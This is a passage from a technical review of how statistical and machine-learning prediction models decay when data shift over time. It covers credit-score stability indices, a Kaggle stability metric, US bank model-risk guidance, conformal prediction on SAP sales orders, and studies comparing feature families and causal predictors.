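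Both errors depend on the number of borrowers. If nothing has changed and the original sample was large, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of bands and n the number of new borrowers. With ten bands and 100 new borrowers, this average is 0.09, and the PSI exceeds 0.10 about a third of the time. With a million new borrowers, chance adds almost nothing to the PSI. In the example above, 100,000 of the million borrowers would have moved from the high-risk band to the low-risk one, but the PSI of 0.081 would still count as stable.

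Potgieter and colleagues propose replacing the index with Σ (q_j − p_j)² / p_j, which is 0.083 in the example, and adjusting the threshold to the number of borrowers and bands. The lender first decides how far a band's share may move before it matters. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the ten-point change in the example would trigger an alarm with a million borrowers but not with 100, because chance could too easily produce it in so small a group.

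Even with a better threshold, the PSI measures shifts in the distribution of scores, not the model's accuracy. Suppose the three bands have default rates of 2%, 5% and 10%, and an advertising campaign changes their shares from 30%, 50% and 20% to 10%, 40% and 50%. The PSI is 0.52, more than twice the threshold for rebuilding the model. If each band still defaults at its old rate, the model's probabilities are as good as before. The lender needs to know that its customers are now riskier, but a new model would not reduce that risk.

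If the shares stay the same but the default rate in the middle band rises from 5% to 12% when payment holidays end, this is concept shift, and the PSI is 0. The middle band is now riskier than the top one, so the model also ranks borrowers wrongly, and the lender will not see this until payments are overdue.

The PSI also doesn't show whether borrowers have shifted towards lower or higher risk. If the shares in the first example had moved the other way, towards high risk, it would still be 0.081. Lockdowns made some borrowers look safer. Breeden notes that people spent less and used less of their available credit, so their credit scores improved during a period of economic distress. A lender that saw its PSI rise in 2020 would have had to look at the bands to learn that its model now rated borrowers as less risky, and the bands would not have shown whether that rating was correct.

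### A competition that penalised decline

In 2024 the consumer lender Home Credit ran a public competition on the data science platform Kaggle to find default models that stay accurate. Ali Medina and Kwong, in *Home Credit Risk Stability II*, describe a dataset of about 1.5 million loan applications, about 3% of which ended in default. The organisers calculated the Gini for each week of the test period, fitted a straight line with slope a through the weekly values, and scored each entry as

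score = mean weekly Gini + 88 × min(0, a) − 0.5 × standard deviation of the residuals

The residuals are the distances of the weekly values from the fitted line. A falling trend lowers the score, a rising trend does not change it, and erratic results lower it slightly.

Suppose one model's Gini falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.56 over 41 weeks, and another's stays level at 0.50. Both have residuals with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first scores 0.58 − 0.088 − 0.01 = 0.482, and the second scores 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49. The second model scores higher, although it ranked applicants less accurately every week. Multiplying the weekly slope by 88 in effect projects the decline to 88 weeks after the middle of the test, when the first model's Gini would be 0.58 − 0.088 = 0.492. That might suit a lender that rarely replaces its models, but one that retrains every few months would earn more with the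 first model.

The formula also rewarded making early predictions worse. *Kaggle Home Credit 暂停评测 & 评分讨论* (Coggle数据科学, 2024) reported in February 2024 that the organisers had paused scoring. It described how a competitor could deliberately weaken a model in the first half of the test period so that it no longer appeared to decline. Lowering the early results of the first model in the example until every week was at 0.56 would raise its score from 0.482 to 0.55.

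The slope is also hard to measure. Tan used a sample of 300,000 applications and tested models on the last 27 weeks. If the applications were spread evenly, each week had about 100 defaults, and chance alone would move a weekly Gini by about 0.06. Over 27 weeks, this gives the slope term a standard error of about 0.13, more than the gap between many competing models. One of Tan's simpler models had an AUROC of about 0.69 but a stability score of around −0.1, because its Gini was falling. Adding three features that summarise payment history raised that score by 0.22 to 0.30, but the confidence intervals all included zero. The gains in AUROC, 0.013 to 0.037, were much smaller but statistically clear in three of four runs. Comparing models on stability therefore takes many more weeks of data, or many more defaults per week, than comparing them on average accuracy.

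### What US regulators ask of banks

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also withdraws a 1997 document on credit scoring models. The new guidance covers statistical models and most machine learning, but excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including those two kinds.

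The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Banks should also compare predictions with actual outcomes. If the error exceeds the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. It may also use an overlay, a manual correction to the model's output. The same principles apply to models bought from other companies, even when the seller keeps the data and code secret.

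The guidance sets no PSI threshold, minimum Gini or retraining schedule. How often a bank monitors a model should depend on the type of model, how much the bank relies on it and how soon new data arrive. If a model predicts default within 12 months, comparing its predictions for April's loans with outcomes cannot reveal an error until the following April, so a bank that follows the guidance still has to decide what to monitor in the meantime.

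The regulators expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Stricter rules can apply to models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. According to Potgieter and colleagues, regulators require the current borrowers to resemble the ones used to build such a model.

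## Eight sales-order predictions under the same shock

Hospitals, grocers and lenders have different data, so it is hard to tell why the pandemic hurt some of their models more than others. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) compares eight prediction tasks that use the same company's orders, split by the same date. In 2020, performance collapsed on three of the tasks and barely dropped on one.

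The orders come from SALT (Sales Autocompletion Linked Business Tables), a dataset from the software company SAP. *SALT* (Klein, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes 500,908 orders, with 2.3 million order lines, that one anonymous company received between 2018 and 2020. Staff fill in some fields of each order, and a model could suggest the rest. The eight tasks are to predict the sales office and sales group that handle the order, the payment terms, the shipping condition, the plant that supplies the goods, the shipping point they leave from, and the delivery terms, which settle who is responsible for transport and insurance. The delivery terms count as two tasks because the system stores them once for the whole order and once for each line.

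### How conformal prediction works

Lee's models return a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They use conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain step by step in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The method starts with a trained model that gives each possible answer a probability, and with n calibration cases, which are labelled cases the model has not seen.

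In the version that Lee uses, the analyst scores each calibration case by listing the answers from most to least likely and adding up their probabilities until the sum includes the right answer. If a model gives four shipping conditions probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and the second is right, the score is 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80. A high score means that the right answer was far down the model's list.

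The analyst then sorts the n scores and takes the k-th smallest, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This value, q, is roughly the 90% quantile of the scores. For a new order, the analyst adds answers to the prediction set, from most to least likely, until their probabilities reach q in total. With q = 0.90 and the probabilities above, the set contains the first three conditions, because the first two total only 0.80.

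The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 90%

Coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which reaches 90% coverage by producing sets too large to be useful.

It does require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. With 99 calibration cases, k is 90. An exchangeable new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. If the new case comes from a later period in which the model makes more errors, its score will tend to rank near the top, and the 90% chance is no longer guaranteed.

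Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, put a limit on the damage. They give each calibration case a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1 and show that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

Here d_i measures how much the distribution of the data would change if the new case swapped places with calibration case i. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if the swap would always be detectable. Suppose 500 calibration cases come from before a structural break, with d = 0.4, and 500 from after it, with d = 0. If every case has a weight of 1, the loss of coverage can be up to 200/1,001, or 20 percentage points. Cutting the weight of the old cases to 0.1 lowers that limit to 20/551, or 3.6 points. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while that of a weighted version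 stayed close to 90%. Weighting helps much less just after a break, when all the calibration cases are old.

### Coverage in 2020

Lee trained LightGBM boosted trees on orders from before February 2020, calibrated them on the first half of the orders from February to June, and tested them on orders from July to December. As a control, Lee repeated the exercise with 2018 as the training year and the second half of 2019 as the test period. The table gives the loss of coverage between validation and test data, in percentage points. The 2020 losses are averages over 50 models that differ only in their random seed. The last column gives the most important feature's share of the model's total feature importance.

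| Task | Loss in 2019 control | Loss in 2020 | Share of top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 0.0 | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping condition | 0.5 | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 2.0 | 71.2 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 1.5 | 18.5 | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms (line) | 0.6 | 11.3 | 28.9% |
| Plant | 1.8 | 10.6 | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms (order) | 1.2 | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 0.1 | 0.1 | 42.6% |

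The small losses in 2019 suggest that something unusual happened in 2020, though not necessarily the pandemic. The validation and test orders both date from 2020, so that year's losses mostly measure the change from the pandemic's first months to its later ones. A reorganisation at the company that summer could have had the same effect, and Klein and colleagues warn that categories in such systems change over time.

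For some predictions, coverage also varied widely between models, so the mean is not typical. For shipping point, mean coverage on the test orders was 72.7% but the median was 89.9%, so coverage stayed high for most models and dropped sharply for a minority. For sales group, the mean was 12.4% and the median 0.5%.

In all three collapsed tasks, the models' predicted probabilities became more concentrated on a few answers, so a company that monitored only its models' uncertainty would have seen an apparent improvement. For shipping condition, the average prediction set shrank from 7.0 answers to 3.0, according to a January 2026 draft of the study. A set is complete once the probabilities of its answers add up to more than q = 0.90, so if a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.92, the set contains only that answer.

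Lee also tried a variant that adds a penalty for each answer after the fifth. It cut the coverage loss for sales group from 73.5 points to 10.4, but it did so with larger sets, which contained on average 232 of the 459 sales groups. It did not help for shipping condition.

### Do later orders contain familiar values?

One possible explanation is that the later orders contained values the models had never seen. The Jaccard index measures this for a single feature:

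overlap = number of values found in both periods / number of values found in either

If customers ordered products A, B, C and D in the first period and C, D and E in the second, two of the five values are shared, and the overlap is 0.4. The company has only 34 sales organisations, most of which recur, and Lee reports an overlap of 0.61 for them. An order number is different for every order, so its overlap is 0. If a model relies on identifiers of single transactions, the values it learned therefore won't appear in later data. The Boston models that relied on old item codes had a similar problem. SAP's description of the dataset allows any field except the eight targets as an input, so a careless user could include the order number.

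The January draft reports an overlap of about zero for all eight tasks, including the one that lost no coverage. If that is right, overlap cannot explain why the tasks' losses differed so much, and the draft concludes that it doesn't. Yet the draft also reports that tasks with less overlap lost more coverage, with a correlation of −0.75. Its guidance is to expect a loss of more than 80 points if the average overlap of the features is below 0.1, and less than 5 points if it is above 0.4.

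Results on clinical trial records raise a similar problem. When the models predicted two outcomes as numbers, the inputs had overlaps of 0.87 and 0.95, and coverage fell by 3.5 and 0.0 points. When they predicted what appear to be the same two outcomes as categories, coverage fell by 63.1 and 52.0 points.

The index also ignores how often each value occurs, unlike the population stability index. In the example, if C and D made up 95% of later orders, a low overlap would matter little. The SALT data has 187,562 products, many of them probably rare, so the two measures could easily give different results.

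### Dependence on a single feature

Lee's other diagnostic measures how much the model relies on its top feature. SHAP values show how far each feature moved a prediction up or down from the average prediction. Averaging the sizes of these contributions over many cases gives each feature's importance. If three features have importances of 5, 3 and 2, the top feature's share is 5/10 = 50%. An analyst can calculate this share before deployment because it needs no later data. The idea is that if one feature supplies half of a model's information and its values stop being informative, the other features cannot make up for it.

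The rank correlation between this share and the loss of coverage is 0.833. To calculate it, rank the eight tasks by each measure, take the difference D between each task's two ranks, and apply

ρ = 1 − 6 ΣD² / [n(n² − 1)]

Payment terms and shipping condition have the same rank on both lists. Sales office is fifth in concentration but eighth in loss, which adds 9 to the sum of squared rank differences. The other five tasks add 1 each, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 14 / (8 × 63) = 0.833.

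With only eight tasks, the correlation depends heavily on single entries. Replacing the average loss for shipping point (18.5 points) with the median (1.2 points) raises ΣD² from 14 to 38 and lowers the correlation to 0.55. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six. The tasks also share orders and inputs, and two predict nearly the same field, so they are less independent than eight separate datasets would be. The correlation was 0.714 in the January draft.

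Lee proposes calling a model vulnerable if its top feature has a share above 40%. Two of the five tasks above that threshold mostly held up: sales office, and shipping point in most runs. Lee attributes the stability of sales office to the recurring sales organisations. A simpler reason is that two offices handle 99% of the orders, so a prediction set containing both is almost always right whatever happens to the features.

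A theorem in the study gives only loose support for the link between concentration and failure. It sets a minimum for the average score after a shift, and this minimum rises with concentration. For shipping condition, the minimum is 0.518, which is below the average calibration score of 0.54, so the theorem alone does not predict any loss there.

### The warning sign on other data and other models

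Adding eight datasets from elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.853 over 16 tasks. Lee expected no shift in four of the eight, which were controls, so their coverage should have held regardless of their concentration. These four show that the method works on stable data, but they don't test whether concentration predicts failure after a shift.

The other four datasets involve a real shift. In data on forest types, a model trained in some areas and tested in another had a top-feature share of 49.8% and lost 81.8 points of coverage, as the rule predicts. Models for gas sensors and body-worn motion sensors had low shares and kept their coverage. The rule failed on KDD Cup 1999, a dataset of network attacks. The top feature's share was only 21.1%, yet coverage fell by 15.9 points on average and by as much as 73.5 in one run. A ninth dataset, from the website Stack Overflow, had a share of 48.9%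 and no loss of coverage. Lee excluded it because it has only three possible answers, which makes high coverage easy to reach. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.654.

The rule also transfers poorly between types of model. CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, depended on its top feature about as much as LightGBM did for shipping condition (53.7%), but lost only 1.1 points. For shipping point, it lost 61.8 points, far more than LightGBM. Among random forests, the correlation between concentration and loss was 0.30. A neural network for sales group lost 78.4 points even though its top feature accounted for only 27.5% of the total importance. Lee therefore limits the diagnostic to boosted trees and advises users to calculate it for the exact model they plan to deploy.

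### Were the later orders really unpredictable?

In *RelBench v2*, Gu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) predicted the same fields over the same dates and found that the fields remained predictable. They compared LightGBM with a graph neural network, which can follow the links from an order to its customers and products. For shipping condition, LightGBM's accuracy fell from 31.9% on the validation orders to 4.9% on the test orders, while the graph network's fell only from 59.2% to 56.9%.

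Klein and colleagues joined the customer and product fields to each order and scored how high the models ranked the right answer, where 1 means always first. For payment terms, XGBoost scored 0.57. LightGBM scored 0.10, below the 0.23 from always listing the most common terms first. The choice of software and inputs therefore caused at least part of the collapse in coverage. Lee lists six fields for the order-level tasks, including the currency and the type of order, but none of them identifies the customer.

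Lee may also have made an error in preparing the data. Lee reports that the field for the organisation's division had completely different values before and after the split. According to Klein and colleagues, this field has only one value in the whole dataset, so it cannot have changed. Lee also reports complete separation for the sales organisations, which contradicts the overlap of 0.61. Numbering the categories separately in each period could produce such results, because the same code would then stand for different things. If the models received data in that form, a coding fault like the one in Boston caused part of their failure. The small losses in the 2019 control are evidence against this explanation, if the control used the same procedure.

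### What retraining recovered

The January draft tested retraining on one collapsed task, shipping condition, over the eleven months from February to December 2020:

| Retraining | Times retrained | Mean coverage | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 22.2% | 10.8% |
| Every six months | 1 | 27.0% | 11.4% |
| Every three months | 3 | 41.1% | 20.7% |
| Every month | 10 | 32.0% | 0.6% |

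Quarterly retraining raised coverage by 19 points, but coverage was still less than half the 90% target. A company relying on these sets would have had to stop using them under any of the four schedules.

The draft recommends quarterly rather than monthly retraining for vulnerable tasks, meaning those with a top-feature share above 40% and no stable second feature. Monthly retraining gave more erratic results, although the difference in mean coverage was not statistically significant. The draft also cites the computing time saved, but this is only about 14 minutes a year.

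The draft recommends no retraining for the remaining tasks. That is reasonable for sales office, where coverage stayed at 99.8% without it. It is harder to justify for plant and the two kinds of delivery terms, where coverage fell by 8.5 to 11.3 points. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles the share of orders whose prediction set doesn't contain the right answer.

The draft also reports results for adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the sets without retraining the model. The method makes the sets larger when recent coverage falls below the target. It did not help where the features were unstable. If a model ranks the right answer near the bottom, the set has to include almost every possible answer to contain it.

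## Feature groups compared in surveys, railways and electricity demand

The sales-order tests measured how much each model depended on a single feature, but not which kinds of feature stay useful over time. Four studies from 2026 provide some evidence on this, covering child deaths in Bangladesh, medical costs in the United States, late trains in the Netherlands and electricity demand in New England.

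The usual way to measure the value of a feature family G, such as demographics or weather, is to train the model again without it. If S is the score on later data,

value of G = S(all features) − S(all features except G)

A value near zero can mean that G is uninformative or that other features carry the same information. For example, wealthier mothers are more likely to give birth in a hospital, so a model that includes wealth may lose little without place of birth. A high value on later data doesn't prove that a feature group has lasted well, because its value may have been higher when the model was new.

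### Child deaths in Bangladesh

In *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction*, Fahim, Huq and colleagues (2026) used national household surveys to predict whether a child would die before age five. They trained a small neural network on 14,380 births from the 2011 and 2014 surveys, including 614 deaths. They used the 2017 survey to choose the network's design and tested it on 11,538 births from the 2022 survey, including 355 deaths.

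| Features | AUROC on 2022 births | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 0.730 | 0.700–0.758 |
| Without birth history (12 features) | 0.638 | 0.607–0.666 |
| Without demographics (10 features) | 0.716 | 0.681–0.743 |
| Without healthcare access (4 features) | 0.737 | 0.707–0.764 |

Birth history includes the child's place in the birth order and the gap since the mother's previous birth. Removing it lowered the AUROC by far more than chance would explain. The healthcare features are antenatal visits, skilled help at the birth, delivery in a health facility and caesareans. The model scored 0.007 higher without them, but that gain is within the variation of up to 0.009 caused by small changes to the network's design. The model doesn't need these four features, but there is no good evidence that they lower its score.

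Fahim and colleagues suggest that changes in health services between surveys may have weakened the healthcare features. But they removed feature groups only in the test on 2022 births, so the healthcare features may have added nothing in 2011 either.

The model as a whole was barely out of date. On 2,387 births from 2022, its AUROC differed by only 0.006 from that of a model trained on a random mix of all four surveys (confidence interval −0.012 to 0.022). But deaths had become harder to predict. When the researchers trained and tested models within a single survey, the AUROC was 0.768 for 2011, 0.753 for 2014 and 0.669 for 2022, although the last test included only 71 deaths. They suggest that as fewer children die from poverty and poor sanitation, a larger share of the remaining deaths comes from causes that household surveys don't record, such as birth defects and complications in labour.

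### Medical costs in the United States

*Who Became Financially Vulnerable After COVID-19?* uses survey records of 27,682 people from 2019 and 27,308 from 2021. A person has high costs if out-of-pocket medical spending exceeds 10% of family income, which was true of 2,004 people across both years.

The loss from staleness mentioned earlier (an AUROC of 0.846 against 0.862 on 2021 data) has no confidence intervals, and the difference of 0.016 could be due to chance. A year of data contains about 1,000 high-cost cases, and with that many, chance alone can move an AUROC of this size by about 0.015 in either direction. If the researchers tested the 2021 model on a fifth of that year's records, its score is based on about 200 cases and could be off by 0.03.

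To measure importance, the researchers shuffled one feature at a time across people. In the boosted-tree model, shuffling the poverty category lowered the AUROC by 0.116, prescription spending by 0.097, insurance by 0.031 and age by 0.029. Shuffling sex or race changed it by less than 0.004. The results aren't reported separately for 2019 and 2021, so they don't show whether any feature became more or less important.

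The two most important features, poverty category and prescriptions, may be stable partly because of how the outcome is defined. A family with an income of $20,000 crosses the 10% threshold at $2,000 of spending, and a family with $100,000 crosses it at $10,000. The researchers left out exact income and total out-of-pocket spending because these define the outcome. But the poverty category is a coarse measure of income, and prescriptions are part of medical spending, so both would predict high costs in any year.

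### Late trains in the Netherlands

In *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network*, Bao, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) measured several feature groups both when the models were new and later. Each row in their data describes one connection between neighbouring stops in one month. The 49,793 rows cover 2019 to 2024, about 692 a month. A connection counts as late in a given month if more than 26.29% of its scheduled trains arrived late or did not run.

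Each XGBoost model was trained on a single month and tested on the same month and on later ones. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on late connections and its accuracy on punctual ones, so guessing scores 0.5. One design splits the data by time, and the other also sets aside 30% of the connections for testing. The table gives the median monthly scores and how often each feature family's distribution changed significantly from one month to the next.

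| Features | Split by time: same month, later months | Split by connection: same month, later months | Month-to-month changes with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network structure | 0.580, 0.611 | 0.583, 0.556 | 6.9% |
| Link weights (recent train numbers) | 0.616, 0.596 | 0.601, 0.569 | 1.4% |
| Operations | 0.587, 0.570 | 0.584, 0.540 | 3.3% |
| Weather | 0.571, 0.499 | 0.571, 0.500 | 84.8% |
| All | 0.634, 0.580 | 0.629, 0.561 | |

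Under the split by time, accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount only for weather and the full feature set, and network structure did better in later months than in the same month. Under the split by connection, accuracy fell significantly for every feature family. One possible reason for the difference is that features such as the distances around a station hardly change, so a model can use them to identify a connection. A model trained on a connection in March can then predict in June that it will be late again, but this doesn't help with connections missing from its training data.

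The result also depends on whether the months are pooled. Pooling them lowered the score for network structure under the split by time from 0.646 to 0.595. Pooling probably favours same-month models, because they have learned whether the month was bad overall. It raised the Gini of some default models in a similar way.

The change of seasons explains the weather result. A decision tree trained on January data might separate stations above 4°C from colder ones. In July every station is above 4°C, so the tree gives them all the same prediction and scores exactly 0.5. Training data from several full years would cover every season, so this test doesn't show that weather is useless for predicting delays.

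The definition of a late connection adds to the problem. A connection counts as late if its share of late trains is above the median for all six years. Many connections are close to that median, so modest changes in punctuality move many of them across it. Suppose three connections have 20%, 24% and 30% of their trains late in May, and only the third counts as late. If each share rises by seven percentage points in autumn, all three count as late, although their order is the same. Depending on the month, between 10% and 90% of connections counted as late.

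With a threshold of 20% instead, network structure showed no significant loss even under the split by connection, but link weights, operations and weather still showed significant losses. The median score with all features fell from 0.639 to 0.553 even with a separate threshold for each calendar month, so label shift can't be the whole explanation.

Simply repeating each connection's label from the previous month beat all the models, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.808. Repeating the label from the same month a year earlier gave 0.719. The models had no feature for a connection's past delays. Bao and colleagues suggest adding such features and comparing the models with the simpler method under the same test conditions.

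### Electricity demand in New England

In *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England*, Ghanavati and Mosallaei (2026) predicted total daily demand, which averaged about 325,000 megawatt-hours. They trained their models on 770 days up to March 2022, used the next 165 days to adjust settings and tested on the 165 days from late August 2022 to early February 2023. The 118 features include weather in six cities, the calendar, demand 1, 7, 14 and 30 days earlier, and eight measures of COVID-19 cases and deaths. The hybrid models also use a neural network's summary of the past 30 days.

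The table gives the root mean squared error in MWh, so lower is better.

| Model | All features | Without COVID-19 measures | Without earlier demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 8,316 | 8,177 | 11,310 |
| XGBoost | 9,507 | 9,435 | 11,062 |
| Hybrid with XGBoost | 9,543 | 9,846 | 10,927 |
| Hybrid with CatBoost | 9,026 | 8,898 | 9,728 |

Removing earlier demand from the model inputs raised the error by 8% to 36% across four models. Removing the COVID-19 measures lowered it by 0.8% to 1.7% in three models and raised it by 3.2% in the fourth. The study gives no confidence intervals, but training XGBoost twice with the same features and settings produced errors of 9,066 and 9,507 MWh. That 441 MWh gap is larger than any of the four COVID-19 effects but smaller than all four effects of earlier demand.

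Another comparison in the same study also suggests that the COVID-19 effects are noise. Among models that already excluded earlier demand, removing the COVID-19 measures too improved two and made two worse. Ghanavati and Mosallaei argue that the measures had become misleading, partly because the daily growth rate of deaths rose from 48th to 26th in CatBoost's ranking of features between the training and test periods. But a feature can rise in this ranking without improving the predictions, because the ranking only measures how much the feature changes them. Growth rates also jump when counts are small, as when an increase from two deaths to six gives a growth rate of 200%.

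Earlier demand is useful because it reflects changes that no other feature records. Suppose normal demand is μ and a model predicts today's demand as μ + φ × (yesterday's demand − μ). If demand permanently falls by δ, the model is wrong by δ on the first day and by (1 − φ) × δ on every later day. With φ = 0.8 and a fall of 20,000 MWh, the error drops to 4,000 MWh on the second day without retraining. A model that uses only weather and the calendar would be wrong by 20,000 MWh until someone retrained it.

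This advantage shrinks for forecasts further ahead. Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, found that models using recent arrivals did better for forecasts less than a week ahead. For forecasts a fortnight or a month ahead, models using only outside information, such as the calendar and population, did as well or better. Weather forecasts did not improve the predictions, and including tourist numbers changed them by fewer than two patients per shift.

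### Which families lasted, and why

| Family | Examples | Result on later data | Larger than the noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and demographic | Birth order, mother's age and education | AUROC fell by 0.092 without birth history and 0.014 without demographics | Birth history yes, demographics no |
| Structural | Links and distances between stations | Better in later months under one split, worse under the other | Yes, in both directions |
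| Recent behaviour | Demand on earlier days | Error rose by 8% to 36% without it | Yes |
| Environmental | Temperature, rain | Trains: no better than guessing after one month of training. Electricity: with the calendar, explained about 85% of the variation | Yes for trains, no interval for electricity |
| Service use | Antenatal visits, prescription spending | AUROC rose by 0.007 without healthcare access; prescription spending ranked second for medical costs | No for healthcare access, no interval for spending |
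| Shock indicators | COVID-19 cases and deaths | Error changed by −1.7% to +3.2% without them | No |

The figures in different rows cannot be compared directly because the outcomes, scores and time spans differ. Weather features performed very differently in the two studies that used them, which suggests that the length of the training data matters as much as the kind of feature.

A feature can last only if its values keep their meaning. Birth order meets this condition, and so does the poverty category, because it compares income with a poverty line that the US government updates every year. Identifiers of single orders don't meet it, because their values never recur. The way a feature is measured also has to stay the same. Grouping codes into clinical concepts protected the Boston models from a change in how the hospital recorded measurements. But official COVID-19 case counts missed more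 infections as people switched to home tests.

A feature can lose its relation to the outcome even if its meaning stays constant and it is measured reliably. Unemployment stopped predicting loan defaults in 2020 because government support helped people without work keep up their payments. Deaths from COVID-19 indicated lower electricity demand in 2020 because offices were closed at the same time. By late 2022 offices had reopened, and deaths no longer indicated lower demand.

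The relation between a feature and the outcome can change even when the feature's distribution is stable. Link weights on the Dutch railways had the most stable distribution of any feature family, yet models that used only link weights lost accuracy under the split by connection. This suggests that their relation to delays changed but doesn't prove it, because the distribution tests compared neighbouring months, and small changes in distribution can add up over several years. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not establish a change in the relation between features and delays.

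### Do causes of the outcome transfer best?

According to one theory, if a feature causes the outcome, the mechanism that connects them should work the same way in other places and periods. A feature that merely accompanies the outcome may stop doing so. If the theory is right, models that use only causes should last longer.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks. For each task, they made a short list of features that almost certainly cause the outcome and a longer list of features that arguably do. For diabetes, the short list has 4 of the 25 features, including education and past smoking, and the longer list has 17. They trained 42,000 models for the main results and compared their accuracy in the original population and in a different one.

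In all 16 tasks, models with all features were the most accurate in the new population, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy when moved to that population than models limited to the short list. Algorithms designed to find stable causal relations did no better than ordinary models using the longer list.

This result is partly due to how little information the short lists contain. For deaths in hospital, the short list had 5 of the 7,491 features. In seven tasks, models using the short list often did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. The longer lists give a fairer comparison, and the loss of accuracy with them was indistinguishable from that of the full models in 15 tasks. The new populations differ mostly by place or social group (race, in the diabetes task), so the study only indirectly tests whether the theory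 holds for changes over time.

In all five tasks that included effects of the outcome, adding those features to the causes improved accuracy in the new population. High blood pressure, for example, is often an effect of diabetes. The birth-history features in Bangladesh may also include an effect of the outcome. If the surveys counted a mother's children at the time of the interview, the count could partly reflect a baby's death, because a mother who loses a baby may have another sooner.

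In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the features on the short lists often did not behave like causes. In the income task, place of birth and race were on the list, but their relation to income varied greatly between populations. Many features outside the lists had a stable relation to the outcome, which helped the models that used all the features. On this view, the theory's assumptions did not hold in the experiment, so the results don't show that the theory is wrong. But if experts who consult the research can't identify the stable causes, developers can't count on identifying them either.

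To show when causes do better, Machlanski and colleagues simulate an outcome

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. With s still at 1 in the test data, using all features works better. With s at −1, using only x works better. Strictly, the equation makes r a cause too, so what the simulation tests is the stability of a relation rather than its causal status.

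The same equation shows how much change it takes. Suppose x and r are independent, b · r has mean 0 and variance V, and the noise has variance 1. With plenty of training data, the expected squared errors are

all features: 1 + (1 − s)² × V

only x: 1 + s² × V

The model with all features is therefore better when s is above 0.5, that is, when more than half of the additional features' original effect remains.

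Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, explain the success of the full models by hidden factors that influence both the features and the outcome. If u is such a factor,

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, u) × p(u|x), summed over the values of u

Even if p(y|x, u) never changes, p(y|x) can change when u becomes more or less common. Suppose 70% of graduates have a high income in regions with a strong economy and 40% in regions with a weak one. If 80% of the graduates in one population live in strong regions, 64% have a high income, compared with 46% in a population where only 20% do. A model trained on the first population using only education will be wrong in the second, even though the rates within each kind of region are the same. Adding local rents would correct much of the error, because rents indicate the state of the economy even though they don't cause high salaries.

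Yesterday's electricity demand likewise doesn't cause today's demand, but it reflects habits and business activity that the other features miss. Weather features for trains and pandemic features for electricity demand didn't reliably improve predictions on later data, even though weather affects trains and the pandemic affected demand.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask when causal knowledge helps a developer who has a few labelled cases from the new population. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to M candidate models, each using a different set of features. For linear regression, they prove that the new cases can identify the best candidate if its expected squared error is lower than the others' by at least about

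log(M) / n

where n is the number of new labelled cases. The developer also needs enough old data to fit the candidates well. If the gap is much smaller, no algorithm can reliably exploit the list of candidates.

Causal knowledge helps most when shifts are large, because large shifts create large gaps between models. In the simulated example, the gap between the two models is |1 − 2s| × V. It is 3V if the relation reverses completely (s = −1) and 0.1V if slightly less than half of it survives (s = 0.45), so finding the better model takes about 30 times as many labelled cases when s = 0.45. A hospital that records hundreds of outcomes a week can use recent data to choose between feature sets, but a lender that waits a year to learn about defaults has to choose mostly on prior knowledge.

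## Temporal benchmarks: how much a better algorithm helps

Many researchers have tried to build algorithms that cope better with changing data. They compare these algorithms on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of datasets used to test every algorithm in the same way. Most benchmarks for tabular data use random splits, which hide decay. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) checked 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks. After excluding faulty datasets, they found 53 in which the data could have drifted during collection, but only 15 datasets included the dates needed for a time-based split.

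### Eight industrial datasets

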